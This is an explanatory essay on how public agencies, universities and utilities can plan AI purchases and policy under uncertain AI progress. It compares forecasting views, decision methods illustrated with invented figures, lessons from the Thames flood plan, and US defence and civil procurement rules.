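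The case for buying early is stronger when staff will mostly learn about their own work than when they will mostly learn to operate a product. Knowing which letters have missing attachments and how to check a reply should stay useful much longer than knowing how to word requests for a particular model, which may be out of date within a year.

The agency may also be able to learn from a pilot without buying the whole system. Suppose a pilot in one office costs $50,000 and handles 5% of the letters, and staff learn half as much from it as they would from the full system. Using the lower value for skills, the pilot brings $10,000 in savings and about $34,000 in learning each year, a total of $44,000. If prices fall at the same rate as before, a yearly benefit of only $37,000 is enough to justify starting now, so the agency should start the pilot and leave the full purchase for later.

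## The dispute over which planning error costs more

A pilot in one office costs the tax agency little, whether AI progress speeds up or stalls. Researchers disagree more about larger commitments. Some think institutions will lose most by preparing too late for very fast progress. Others think institutions will waste money, or do harm, if they plan around capability curves at all.

### Preparing before it is too late

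MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI that can replace human researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that each year human research effort grows by less than 5%, while the total mental work AI can do grows more than twentyfold. Even if AI improved half as fast, its total work could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. These projections extrapolate far beyond a short record and rely partly on an informal estimate from Anthropic. They accept that progress could slow down first, but their advice on planning requires only a serious chance that it won't.

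Institutions would struggle if a century of technological change came in a decade, because people and procedures would not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Fixed schedules can cause delays even in an emergency. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

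MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions should leave some of these problems to later, more capable AI. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, a laboratory gains little by searching for new drugs by hand today. But other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. For example, someone could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then control the better systems that came later.

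Some chances to act also disappear early. The United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of very advanced AI, since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They would have to agree before either country wins, because the winner would have no reason to share.

The argument about lead times applies to ordinary institutions too. Negotiating a treaty, setting up an institution or training a person takes years, and better AI would not necessarily speed these up much. An AI system might draft new rules on automated tax decisions in minutes, but the tax agency would still have to consult the public and wait for parliament.

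Some of MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations are fairly mundane. They note that officials in sensitive US and UK government posts can't easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments could revise their rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with suppliers and start training staff. Otherwise, an agency that takes two years to approve software will get every new system two years late.

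MacAskill and Moorhouse compare preparation to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. They say much preparation costs little if it proves unnecessary. For example, a government can decide in advance how to respond if tests find a dangerous new ability in an AI system, and until then it pays for little more than the tests. The comparison fits some of their other proposals less well, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries, which could be expensive whether or not the danger came.

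### Planning for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, start from how organisations adopted earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and their spread through the economy. Methods can improve suddenly, but organisations still have to learn where a product fails and change how they work. Much of what organisations know is not written down, so each may have to learn these lessons and make these changes separately. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

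Electricity is one of their main precedents. It had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think test results are a poor guide to AI's effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models recall well. The work that would change the profession most if AI could do it, such as preparing legal filings, has no single correct answer and is much harder to test.

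Narayanan and Kapoor reject the usual way of comparing two errors, multiplying each possible loss by its probability. Insurers can do this for car accidents because they have records of many similar accidents. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and estimates of their probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They aim for *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and keep working through a shock. Governments can build it through technical expertise, early-warning systems and mandatory reporting of failures.

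A government that moves too fast can lose people's trust. New York City, for example, released a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But waiting is also risky, because people already ask commercial chatbots about tax and welfare rules. If governments offer nothing better, companies will take over part of the government's job with less accountability.

#### Their response to the progress of 2026

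Slow adoption offers little protection against people who misuse AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a large institution. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to strengthen their defences, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

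Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). By their account, Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government powers. They consider investing in resilience less burdensome than restricting AI companies, but admit that the US government is not good at the coordination that resilience requires.

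By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and said that institutions needed serious reforms. They still thought human and organisational change would set the pace, but they wanted to speed up some of that change. For example, if clinical trials delayed new medicines more than drug discovery did, they wanted to know whether trials could be faster.

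Their view could fail if AI begins to improve itself without human help. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" that happens. In a separate note, Narayanan uses software engineering to explain why automating tasks may not be enough to make it happen. Many teams now have AI write almost all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

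METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that AI research may be different, but the finding covered only well-specified tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. AI may therefore be speeding up research a good deal while people still have to direct it.

### RAND's refusal to choose a timeline

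Sarma and colleagues examine the claim that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AI that can do most economically valuable work arrived in the early 2030s, an unprepared government could face dangerous systems without safeguards or coherent rules. If it arrived in 2050, a government that had prepared in the 2020s would have paid early for skilled staff, testing and monitoring, but these would have been useful anyway.

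Critics of the claim first argue that the money could have been spent on other things. Rules written too early can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never tried to make. Critics also argue that if a possible catastrophe is enough to justify one more safety measure, it can justify almost any amount of spending.

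Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives, without taking a side in the dispute. They think technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having whenever it arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is far off. A government that adopts either policy should state which timeline it assumes and plan to reconsider the policy.

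They also match three areas of policy to different signals, which they want officials to use as prompts for judgment, not automatic triggers.

| Policy area | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security | When tests show a dangerous ability, before the system's release | A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger before anyone sells it |
| Innovation | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Research programmes and skilled workforces take years to build, and stopping and starting is costly |
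| Labour | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

Even in labour policy, a government has to do some work before it sees the effects. It can wait to decide which workers to help, but it needs years to pass laws on unemployment insurance and portable benefits and to expand retraining. If it doesn't start early, people could lose their jobs before any help is available.

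The advice on innovation covers kinds of spending that lose value at very different rates. A university that trains AI researchers every year will probably keep much of the benefit if progress slows, but one that buys chips years before it needs them loses money as better chips become cheaper.

Sarma and colleagues admit that under the shortest timelines, much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time. A five-year programme to train AI inspectors would not help a government that needs them in two years. They therefore recommend starting immediately and prioritising measures that take effect quickly.

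### What the disagreement depends on

MacAskill and Moorhouse, Narayanan and Kapoor, and the RAND researchers all want governments to have more technical expertise. They disagree more about commitments that are useful only if AI capability reaches everyday use within their lead time.

The history of electricity suggests that a new technology will rarely transform a large organisation within three years. But the combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew almost fivefold in one year, so some customers are buying AI quickly, even if revenue doesn't measure how much they benefit. The tax agency has some control over how quickly it adopts AI, but it can't control how soon taxpayers use AI to write appeals or criminals use it to forge documents.

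Whether an institution can catch up later depends on what it lacks. The agency can buy more AI subscriptions next month, possibly at a lower price, but it can't quickly get a law that takes three years to pass. If it waits for convincing evidence before starting on that law, and the evidence arrives one year before it needs the law, the law will be two years late, however much the agency spends. MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for starting early is therefore much stronger for laws and training than for equipment.

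People also disagree about whether early spending keeps its value if progress slows. The unfinished nuclear plants in Washington State lost almost all their value, while some of the empty conduits laid during the internet boom proved useful later.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a measure costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* if AI progress is fast, but only a smaller benefit *V* if it is slow. As long as *B* is more than *C*, the measure is worth its cost on average if the chance of fast progress is greater than

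(*C* − *V*) / (*B* − *V*)

If *V* is at least as large as *C*, the measure is worth taking either way, and planners don't have to estimate the chance. This is the appeal of what Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" policies. For other measures, planners have to judge whether the chance is above the threshold, but they don't need its exact value. A measure that would be ready too late has a low *B*, and if *B* is less than *C*, no forecast of fast progress can justify it.

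### Opposite answers inside one agency

Two decisions in the same agency can have very different thresholds. Suppose the tax agency could spend $2 million on better protection against fraud and hacking. This would prevent $1.5 million in losses if AI progress is slow, and $20 million if fast progress makes attacks much more common. The threshold is 0.5/18.5, so the agency should buy the protection if the chance of fast progress is more than about 3%.

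The agency could also stop replacing clerks who leave. If AI can soon do their work, this saves $3 million. If it can't, the backlog and the training of new clerks cost $9 million more than the agency saves on wages. Here *C* is zero, *B* is 3 and *V* is −9, so the threshold is 9/12, or 75%.

With these invented figures, a manager who puts the chance of fast progress at 10% and one who puts it at 70% should both buy the protection and keep replacing clerks. Under-extrapolating costs more in security, and over-extrapolating costs more in staffing. The managers need to settle their disagreement only for decisions where the better choice changes at a probability between 10% and 70%.

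Making a decision easier to reverse also moves the threshold. If the agency could hire trained clerks at short notice, limiting its loss to $1 million, it should stop replacing clerks who leave once the chance of fast progress exceeds 25%. The two managers would then disagree about what to do.

Other institutions face similar differences between decisions.

| Decision | Cost if AI progress disappoints | Cost of acting too late | Usually the cheaper mistake |
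|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry approves AI tools and trains staff | Some staff time | Months or years without useful tools | Acting too early |
| A university closes a course because AI may replace the skill | A shortage of trained people for years | Some graduates with less useful skills | Acting too late |
| A university buys AI chips in advance | Idle equipment that loses value | Higher rental costs or a wait for delivery | Acting too late |
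| A utility builds a power station for data centres | Decades of higher bills | Years of power shortages | Neither |

Narayanan makes a similar argument about people's skills. Someone who stops learning because they expect AI to do everything soon may waste the best years for building skills that complement it.

The power station is the hardest of these decisions because both mistakes are expensive and last for years. The utility can't wait for proof of demand, and it can't count on another use for the station if the data centres never come. It has to judge how likely the growth is, even though experts disagree.

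## Decision methods for uncertain growth

The utility faces *deep uncertainty*, the planners' term for a situation in which experts can't agree on how likely each future is. Four methods can help: minimax regret, robust decision making, assumption-based planning and adaptive pathways. Their differences are easiest to see when one institution applies all four to the same decision.

### An invented contract

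Suppose a benefits agency needs a new AI system to help its caseworkers assess claims, and its contracts normally run for five years. It could sign a *fixed contract* for a system built around what AI can do today. It could *bet on the curve* by ordering a system for the abilities it expects AI to have in three years and cutting recruitment now. It could buy on *short terms*, testing each system on the agency's closed claims before every one-year renewal, and keep its data in a form that any supplier can use. Or it could *wait* two years before choosing.

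The agency considers three futures: fast growth lasts all five years, fast growth slows after one year, or AI keeps improving on benchmarks but hardly gets better at casework. The table gives the agency's assumed net savings over five years, in millions of dollars, compared with keeping its present system and staff.

| Option | Fast growth holds | Growth slows after a year | Casework barely improves |
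|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contract | 10 | 14 | 8 |
| Bet on the curve | 40 | −6 | −30 |
| Short terms | 34 | 16 | 6 |
| Wait | 18 | 6 | 0 |

The fixed contract saves less if growth is fast than if it slows, because claimants will also use better AI and send longer claims and appeals. Betting on the curve loses money in two futures because it leaves the agency with a backlog and too few trained caseworkers. The figures for short terms already include the $5 million that flexibility costs in higher yearly prices, staff to run the tests and repeated tenders.

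### Minimax regret

A plan's *regret* in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any available plan would have had. If growth slows, betting on the curve loses $6 million while short terms save $16 million, so betting on the curve has a regret of $22 million. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who can't assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

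| Option | Fast growth holds | Growth slows after a year | Casework barely improves | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contract | 30 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Bet on the curve | 0 | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| Short terms | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Wait | 22 | 10 | 8 | 22 |

Short terms have by far the smallest maximum regret, although they are the best option in only one of the three futures. They would remain the choice even if flexibility were a good deal more expensive. Each extra million dollars spent on flexibility adds a million to the maximum regret of short terms, which would equal the $22 million for waiting if flexibility cost $21 million in total.

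By then, however, short terms are a poor choice because they save no more than waiting if growth is fast, and less than waiting in the other two futures. A manager who gave the three futures equal weight would have switched to the fixed contract once flexibility cost more than $13 million. Minimax regret favors flexibility up to a higher cost because it ranks options only by their largest regret, however unlikely the future in which that regret occurs.

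An option that nobody would choose can also change the rule's recommendation. Suppose flexibility costs $13 million. With all four options on the list, the rule recommends buying on short terms. Removing the option of betting on the curve lowers the best possible result under fast growth from $40 million to $26 million. This makes the regret from waiting much smaller, and the rule now recommends waiting. An official who wanted a particular answer could therefore get it by adding a reckless proposal to the list. The agency should calculate the regrets with and without its most extreme option, and be suspicious of the result if the recommendation changes.

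### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed *robust decision making* in the early 2000s to test plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures instead of a few. Analysts run a plan through a computer model under many combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best plan in only a few.

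The agency can do a small version by hand. Suppose it relies on AI capability continuing to grow on trend, and in two years it will have lost so many caseworkers that AI must handle claims that take a person eight hours. The leading model has a time horizon of 16 hours on software tests, but a shorter one on benefits claims. The table shows how quickly the horizon on claims would have to grow for the plan to work.

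| How much shorter the horizon is on claims | Horizon on claims today | Doublings needed in two years | Slowest doubling time that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2 hours | 2 | 12 months |
| 32 times | 30 minutes | 4 | 6 months |
| 128 times | 7.5 minutes | 6 | 4 months |

At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, the plan works if the gap is 8-fold and fails if it is 32-fold. Naam calculated a gap close to 32-fold for OpenAI's internal work. The agency can't know the future doubling time, but before it signs, it can measure the gap in a few weeks by testing AI on closed claims.

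Analysts can also work out what someone would have to believe to prefer a plan other than short terms before estimating any probabilities. With the payoffs above and the remaining probability split evenly between the other two futures, betting on the curve beats short terms only for someone at least 83% sure that fast growth will hold. The fixed contract beats short terms only for someone at least 87% sure that casework will barely improve. Managers whose views fall between these thresholds can all choose short terms, even if they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

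These methods depend on the model including the right causes of failure. If the analysts leave out the chance that a court forbids automated decisions, running the model more times will not reveal it.

### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-based planning* starts from a written plan and needs no computer model. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and published it in the early 1990s. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that are *load-bearing*, meaning the plan fails without them, and *vulnerable*, meaning they could prove false within the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose *signposts* that would show the assumption failing, *shaping actions* that make it more likely to hold, and *hedging actions* that limit the damage if it doesn't.

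Applied to the agency's idea of cutting recruitment, the method might give the following.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on benchmarks will carry over to claims | A test on closed claims every three months | Give suppliers practice claims that are not in the test | Keep recruiting at half the usual rate |
| The law will let software draft decisions | Court rulings and the progress of new legislation | Ask the ministry for a clear rule | Have a caseworker sign every decision |
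| Former caseworkers would come back if needed | Time taken to fill vacancies | Offer part-time contracts to people who leave | Keep a small training team |

This takes a few people a few days, and it can expose weaknesses that a model would leave out, such as the legal one. But it gives no way to weigh the downsides of a hedge against the harm the failure would do, so recruiting at half the usual rate could be far too cautious or not nearly cautious enough.

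Planners also have to be willing to act on what they find. Seattle's study cast doubt on a key assumption behind the Washington nuclear plants six months before the contracts, but 88 utilities signed them anyway.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues in the Netherlands developed *adaptive pathways* for water management, where an institution may have to make a series of decisions over many decades. Planners first find each measure's *tipping point*, the condition under which it no longer works. They then map which measures could follow it. The institution commits only to the first part of a pathway and watches for signs that it is time to switch measures.

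The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, the plan to protect London from tidal flooding. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, opened in 1984. England's Environment Agency closes it when a high tide or storm would otherwise send water over the walls upstream. The government approved the plan in 2012, assuming that extreme water levels would rise by 90 centimetres by 2100. The plan also includes preparations for a worst case of 2.7 metres (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017, *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*).

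#### Thresholds before dates

The planners first tied measures to water levels, then estimated when the water would reach those levels. The thresholds on one of the plan's main routes were roughly as follows.

| Rise in water level | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Turn the barrier's gates beyond their normal closed position to hold back more water, and restore higher walls upstream |
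| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the defences downstream |

This route could cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres. Other routes lead to a new barrier, or eventually to a barrage that keeps the tide out permanently. The routes don't separate until the water has risen by more than 50 centimetres, so London did not have to choose between them in 2012.

The planners find a *decision point* by counting back from the threshold by the lead time. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008), written while the plan was being prepared, adds that the decision point should allow for uncertainty. If an indicator moves away from what the planners assumed, they have to review the plan. They may then keep the same measures and change the dates, or switch to another route.

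The Environment Agency still separates the heights that flood defences must reach from the deadlines for reaching them. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that the deadlines may move if projections change, but the heights will not. An institution planning for AI could likewise start by agreeing on what a system must be able to do before the institution relies on it. Staff can agree on that standard even if they disagree about when a system will meet it.

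#### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency tracks sea level, the condition of the defences, and the number of people and homes at risk. The first full update came out in 2023, and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed.

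| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise the defences downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had projected, which gave no reason to change the 2070 date. But the rise was making the agency close the barrier more often, and the barrier needs time between closures for maintenance. That was a reason to raise the upstream defences sooner, because higher walls let the agency leave the gates open for more tides.

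The other changes corrected the planners' estimates of their own speed. The choice about the barrier was moved forward by ten years to leave time for planning and approval. Downstream, the deadline stayed the same but the estimated planning time doubled or tripled, so work that could have started in 2035 now has to start between 2025 and 2030. In the plan's first decade, its sea-level forecast was more accurate than its forecast of how long people would take to prepare. An institution that tracks AI benchmarks but has never checked how long its own purchases take could make the same mistake.

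#### A deadline that may already be too late

In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They again blamed frequent use. Closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, about the most that still allows engineers to maintain the barrier properly. A new barrier could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build.

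If it does take 30 years, London would have to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would be 10 to 20 years late. If it takes 20 years, a decision in 2040 would be just in time for the later date. The Environment Agency still publishes a deadline of 2070 and says it is assessing the options. The agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page in the same month as the newspaper report.

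In one sense the monitoring worked, since officials noticed the problem at least 24 years before the earliest replacement date. But the planners had assumed they could safely choose a new barrier later, and a longer lead time and an earlier need may have used up all the time they thought they had. A plan that relies on deciding late needs a generous margin in case the work takes longer or the need comes sooner than expected.

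#### Keeping the routes open

Delaying a decision has drawbacks even when nothing is being built. The Environment Agency has not yet chosen among seven options for the barrier, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for all seven, and it has to secure the land for a new barrier by 2050. It has marked out two areas of interest, of four and seven square kilometres, in a region where developers badly want land. Bloemen and colleagues note that reserving land this way takes political willpower.

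For the benefits agency, the equivalent of the land is anything it could not get quickly later, such as the right to take its data to another supplier, a set of closed claims for testing, and the legal authority to let AI draft decisions. These have option value, so the agency should arrange them before it needs them.

Bloemen and colleagues also studied the Dutch Delta Programme, which uses pathways to plan flood defences and freshwater supply for much of the Netherlands. In a survey of 645 people at its 2013 congress, 72% agreed that the programme connected short-term decisions with long-term goals, but only 47% rated its use of pathways to allow later switches positively. Those who worked on the strategies found tipping points among the hardest things to determine, and calculations of the value of flexibility were often too complex to use. A formal evaluation in 2016 found it too early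 to judge whether adaptability was helping in practice. Several of the researchers worked on the two programmes, so their generally favourable view should be treated with some caution, though they report the difficulties openly.

Sea level is also easy to track. River floods are harder because they vary so much from year to year that, even with rapid climate change, detecting a statistically sound change in peak flows could take three or four decades. AI is difficult because it changes too quickly, and can pass several thresholds between two reviews. A sea level rise of 90 centimetres in a century averages about 9 centimetres between ten-year updates, well under half the distance between most of the plan's early thresholds. An AI time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 145,000-fold in ten years.

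### A trigger for growing capability

The benefits agency can use the same idea of working back from a threshold, but it has to allow for exponential growth. Call the level of capability that matters *M*, the lead time *L* and the doubling time *d*. Growth over the lead time will multiply today's level, *m*, by 2^(*L*/*d*). The agency should act when the result equals *M*, which gives the trigger

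*m* = *M* × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

The rule assumes that the agency can use the AI available on the day of delivery. If the contract ties the agency to the model on sale when it signed, growth during the lead time doesn't help it, and it should wait until the metric reaches *M* itself.

Suppose an institution wants AI that can complete software projects that take one working month (167 hours). The table gives the trigger for METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and for the faster pace of 3.6 months. It also shows what happens if the planner assumes the wrong one.

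| Lead time | Trigger if doubling takes 3.6 months | Trigger if it takes 7 months | Assumed 7, really 3.6 | Assumed 3.6, really 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 10 minutes | 4.7 hours | 17 months late | 34 months early |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours | 6 months late | 11 months early |
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours | 3 months late | 6 months early |

With a three-year lead time, the two triggers differ by a factor of 29, and a planner who picks the wrong one will miss the right date by a year and a half or almost three years. With a six-month lead time they differ by a factor of less than two. The error in months is the lead time multiplied by

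(true doubling time / assumed doubling time) − 1

where a negative result means the system arrives late. Halving the lead time therefore halves the error, whatever the growth rate turns out to be.

By METR's figures, AI has already passed both of the three-year triggers. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours in November 2025, so an institution with a three-year lead time that needs month-long software work should have started by then on either assumption. The six-month triggers are harder to use because both are well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May 2026. An institution with a short lead time therefore needs tests that are reliable at its trigger level.

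#### Using it on claims

The benefits agency should set *M* from its own work. If it wants AI to handle claims that take a caseworker eight hours, a 36-month lead time puts the trigger at a task of 28 seconds or 14 minutes, depending on the doubling time. Few managers would sign a five-year contract because AI could complete a 28-second task. With a six-month lead time, the trigger is 2.5 or 4.4 hours, which is close enough to the real work for a test to be informative.

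These horizons should be for the success rate that the agency needs, which will be well above METR's 50%.

The agency also has to allow for the time between tests, since AI could pass the trigger the day after one. If it tests every three months, it should add three months to the lead time in the formula, which lowers the six-month triggers to 1.4 and 3.3 hours.

Repeated testing can set off a trigger by chance. Suppose the agency will expand its use of AI once a system correctly decides 300 closed claims in a row. A system that makes mistakes in one claim in a hundred has only a 5% chance of passing a single test. But if the agency runs a fresh test every three months for five years, a system that never improves has a 63% chance of passing at least once. Requiring two passes in a row cuts that to about 4%. It also delays expansion, because even a system that makes only one mistake in a thousand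 claims will fail one test in four.

### Whether anyone acts on a trigger

Sarma and colleagues doubt that thresholds should trigger automatic responses. AI systems have already passed professional exams, reached top scores on benchmarks meant to last for years, and attracted huge numbers of users very quickly. Each would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, yet none changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues say this is because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people disagree about what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

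Xavier, by contrast, wants public bodies to adopt "if-then" rules that automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent reviews, closer human oversight or suspension when AI shows certain abilities or certain incidents occur. His framework also includes reviews every three or six months. He has not tested it, so it provides no evidence that officials would let such rules take effect.

RAND's examples are weaker evidence against triggers than they first appear, because they don't show what would happen if an institution had committed money and authority beforehand. When an AI system passed the bar exam, no government had promised to respond, no budget depended on the result, and no official had the job of deciding what to do next. The examples do show that impressive results alone don't change policy.

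The first ten years of the Thames flood plan came with a budget of £350 million, and the Dutch government set aside €17 billion for its flood programme up to 2028. Bloemen and colleagues think that a clear picture of the long-term routes helped to secure such funding. The agency changed its deadlines when the Thames reviews found problems, so committing in advance can at least make an institution look at the evidence and revise its plan.

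It is less clear that adaptive planning can make anyone carry out the expensive part. The early budgets mostly paid for work worth doing in almost any future, while a £20 billion barrier still depends on a decision by ministers. In the Netherlands, 43% of those surveyed worried about keeping the ability to adapt once responsibility passed from the central programme back to ministries and local bodies. People who agreed to a trigger may have left by the time it matters, and their successors may want to spend the money on something else.

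Committing money in advance also doesn't address RAND's other complaint, that thresholds are hard to define. It may even make a badly chosen threshold more dangerous, because the institution will act on it. If the agency had promised to stop recruiting once AI reached some score on a public benchmark, it would have committed itself to the mistake that its tests on closed claims could have prevented.

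The agency should commit more firmly to responses that it can easily undo. A good result on its claims test could automatically release $1 million from a reserve to extend a pilot, because the agency can stop the pilot if the result was a fluke. A sudden rise in mistakes could automatically suspend the system, as Xavier proposes, if enough caseworkers remain to take over. Cutting recruitment is much harder to reverse, so its trigger should only require the board to make a decision within, say, 60 days, using the test results.

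Sarma and colleagues accept something close to this, since their own triggers, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, only start a reassessment. The remaining dispute is about how much should happen without a further decision. A false alarm does little harm if it triggers a reversible step costing $1 million. But people will want to decide again before they build a barrier across the Thames or train a workforce over several years, so the plan has to leave enough time for that decision.

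## How public bodies, universities and utilities plan for AI

The US Department of War wants its staff to have new AI models within 30 days of public release, although its budget process still takes about two years to fund a new idea. This contrast is common among institutions that have found ways to start using AI quickly and to leave contracts sooner, but still commit money for buildings, power lines and large programmes years ahead. These institutions have also published many rules but far fewer results.

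### The 30-day deadline in US defence

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January, the Secretary of War told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for staff to have the latest models within 30 days of release (Department of War, 2026). The department is to treat meeting this deadline as a primary criterion when it chooses models.

The rule guards against underestimating future AI progress. At METR's doubling times, a time horizon grows by only 11% to 26% in 30 days, so if the department really can replace its models every month, it hardly needs to forecast what they will be able to do.

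Replacing an old model with a new one under an existing contract doesn't require waiting for a new budget. The Secretary also told programme managers to insist on modular systems with documented connections, so that another company can replace one part without the main contractor's help. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

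Thirty days leaves little time for testing. The strategy openly accepts this on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that does not behave quite as intended. Some uses of AI can still be tested in that time. If a clerk needs ten minutes to mark a letter, the tax agency's test of 300 letters takes 50 hours, so the agency could repeat it every month. But the strategy also covers AI that helps to plan military campaigns, for which nobody has 300 closed cases with known right answers.

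The Department of War reports that over 1.6 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil, its main AI platform, in the first six months, about half of the three million people the platform is meant to serve eventually. The figure counts users but doesn't measure what they achieved or how old the models were, so we can't use it to judge whether the department meets its deadline.

The Secretary wants future funding to depend mainly on measures of how much tools are used and how they affect missions. Use is much easier to measure, so a popular tool could stay funded for years without saving anyone much work. The department also plans to spend heavily on computing, including data centres, which it will still own or owe money for if models stop improving.

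### Requests for a more flexible defence budget

Reform of the budget process itself has moved more slowly. In January 2025 the Department of Defense reported on 26 reform initiatives, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Issues PPBE Reform Implementation Report*. Congress has ordered a team from across the department to oversee the changes that the Commission on PPBE Reform recommended. The most concrete proposals are in the department's *Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform* (2025), which went to Congress that July.

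| Subject | Rule at the time | Request to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Operating money | Expires after one year | 5% lasts for two years |
| Research money that officials can move without prior approval | $15 million or 20% of the budget line, whichever is less | $25 million, or $100 million within science and technology |
| Procurement money that officials can move without prior approval | $15 million or 20% of the budget line, whichever is less | $40 million |
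| Software | Separate funds for development, purchase and maintenance | Any of these funds for the software's whole life |

The 20% limit matters most for small programmes. Under the old rule, officials could add only $4 million to a $20 million AI research project without asking the congressional committees. The proposed rule would let them more than double the project's budget.

Money that expires after a year also encourages early buying. An official who expects a better AI system in November still has a reason to sign a contract in September, before the fiscal year ends and the money is lost. Letting institutions carry 5% of it into a second year would give them a little room to wait.

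The request on software deals with a different delay, the time staff lose deciding which fund should pay for a change. Fixing a fault usually comes out of the maintenance fund and adding a new feature out of the research fund, but programmers may do both in the same piece of code. Staff can break the law if they choose the wrong fund.

The Army asked for even more freedom in a pilot covering small drones and defences against them. It wanted to move money between any programmes in the group, giving Congress 15 days' notice of larger transfers. If the pilot works, the time needed to change a plan could fall from months to weeks.

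All of these changes apply after Congress has granted the money, so they would not shorten the two years or more before that. They are also only requests, so they are not evidence of faster delivery.

### Contracts that civil agencies can leave

The rules for civil agencies focus more on being able to leave a contract than on getting the newest model. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22, Vought (2025) told agencies to protect themselves against *vendor lock-in*, which makes changing suppliers too expensive. Contracts can require a supplier to hand over what it has learned, keep data and models in a form that others can use, and give the agency rights to any code the agency paid for. Vought also advised agencies to favour suppliers that don't require a minimum spend or a fixed contract length.

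Agencies must secure the right to test a system regularly, for example every three or six months. Their own tests must use data that resembles their real work and that the supplier can't see. Vought also encouraged them to make suppliers show that a new version meets set standards before it goes into use, and go back to the previous version if it fails. Where practical, an agency should decide in advance what would make it stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance.

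These terms shorten the lock-in period, which limits the loss from either planning error, but they don't make the original purchase any faster.

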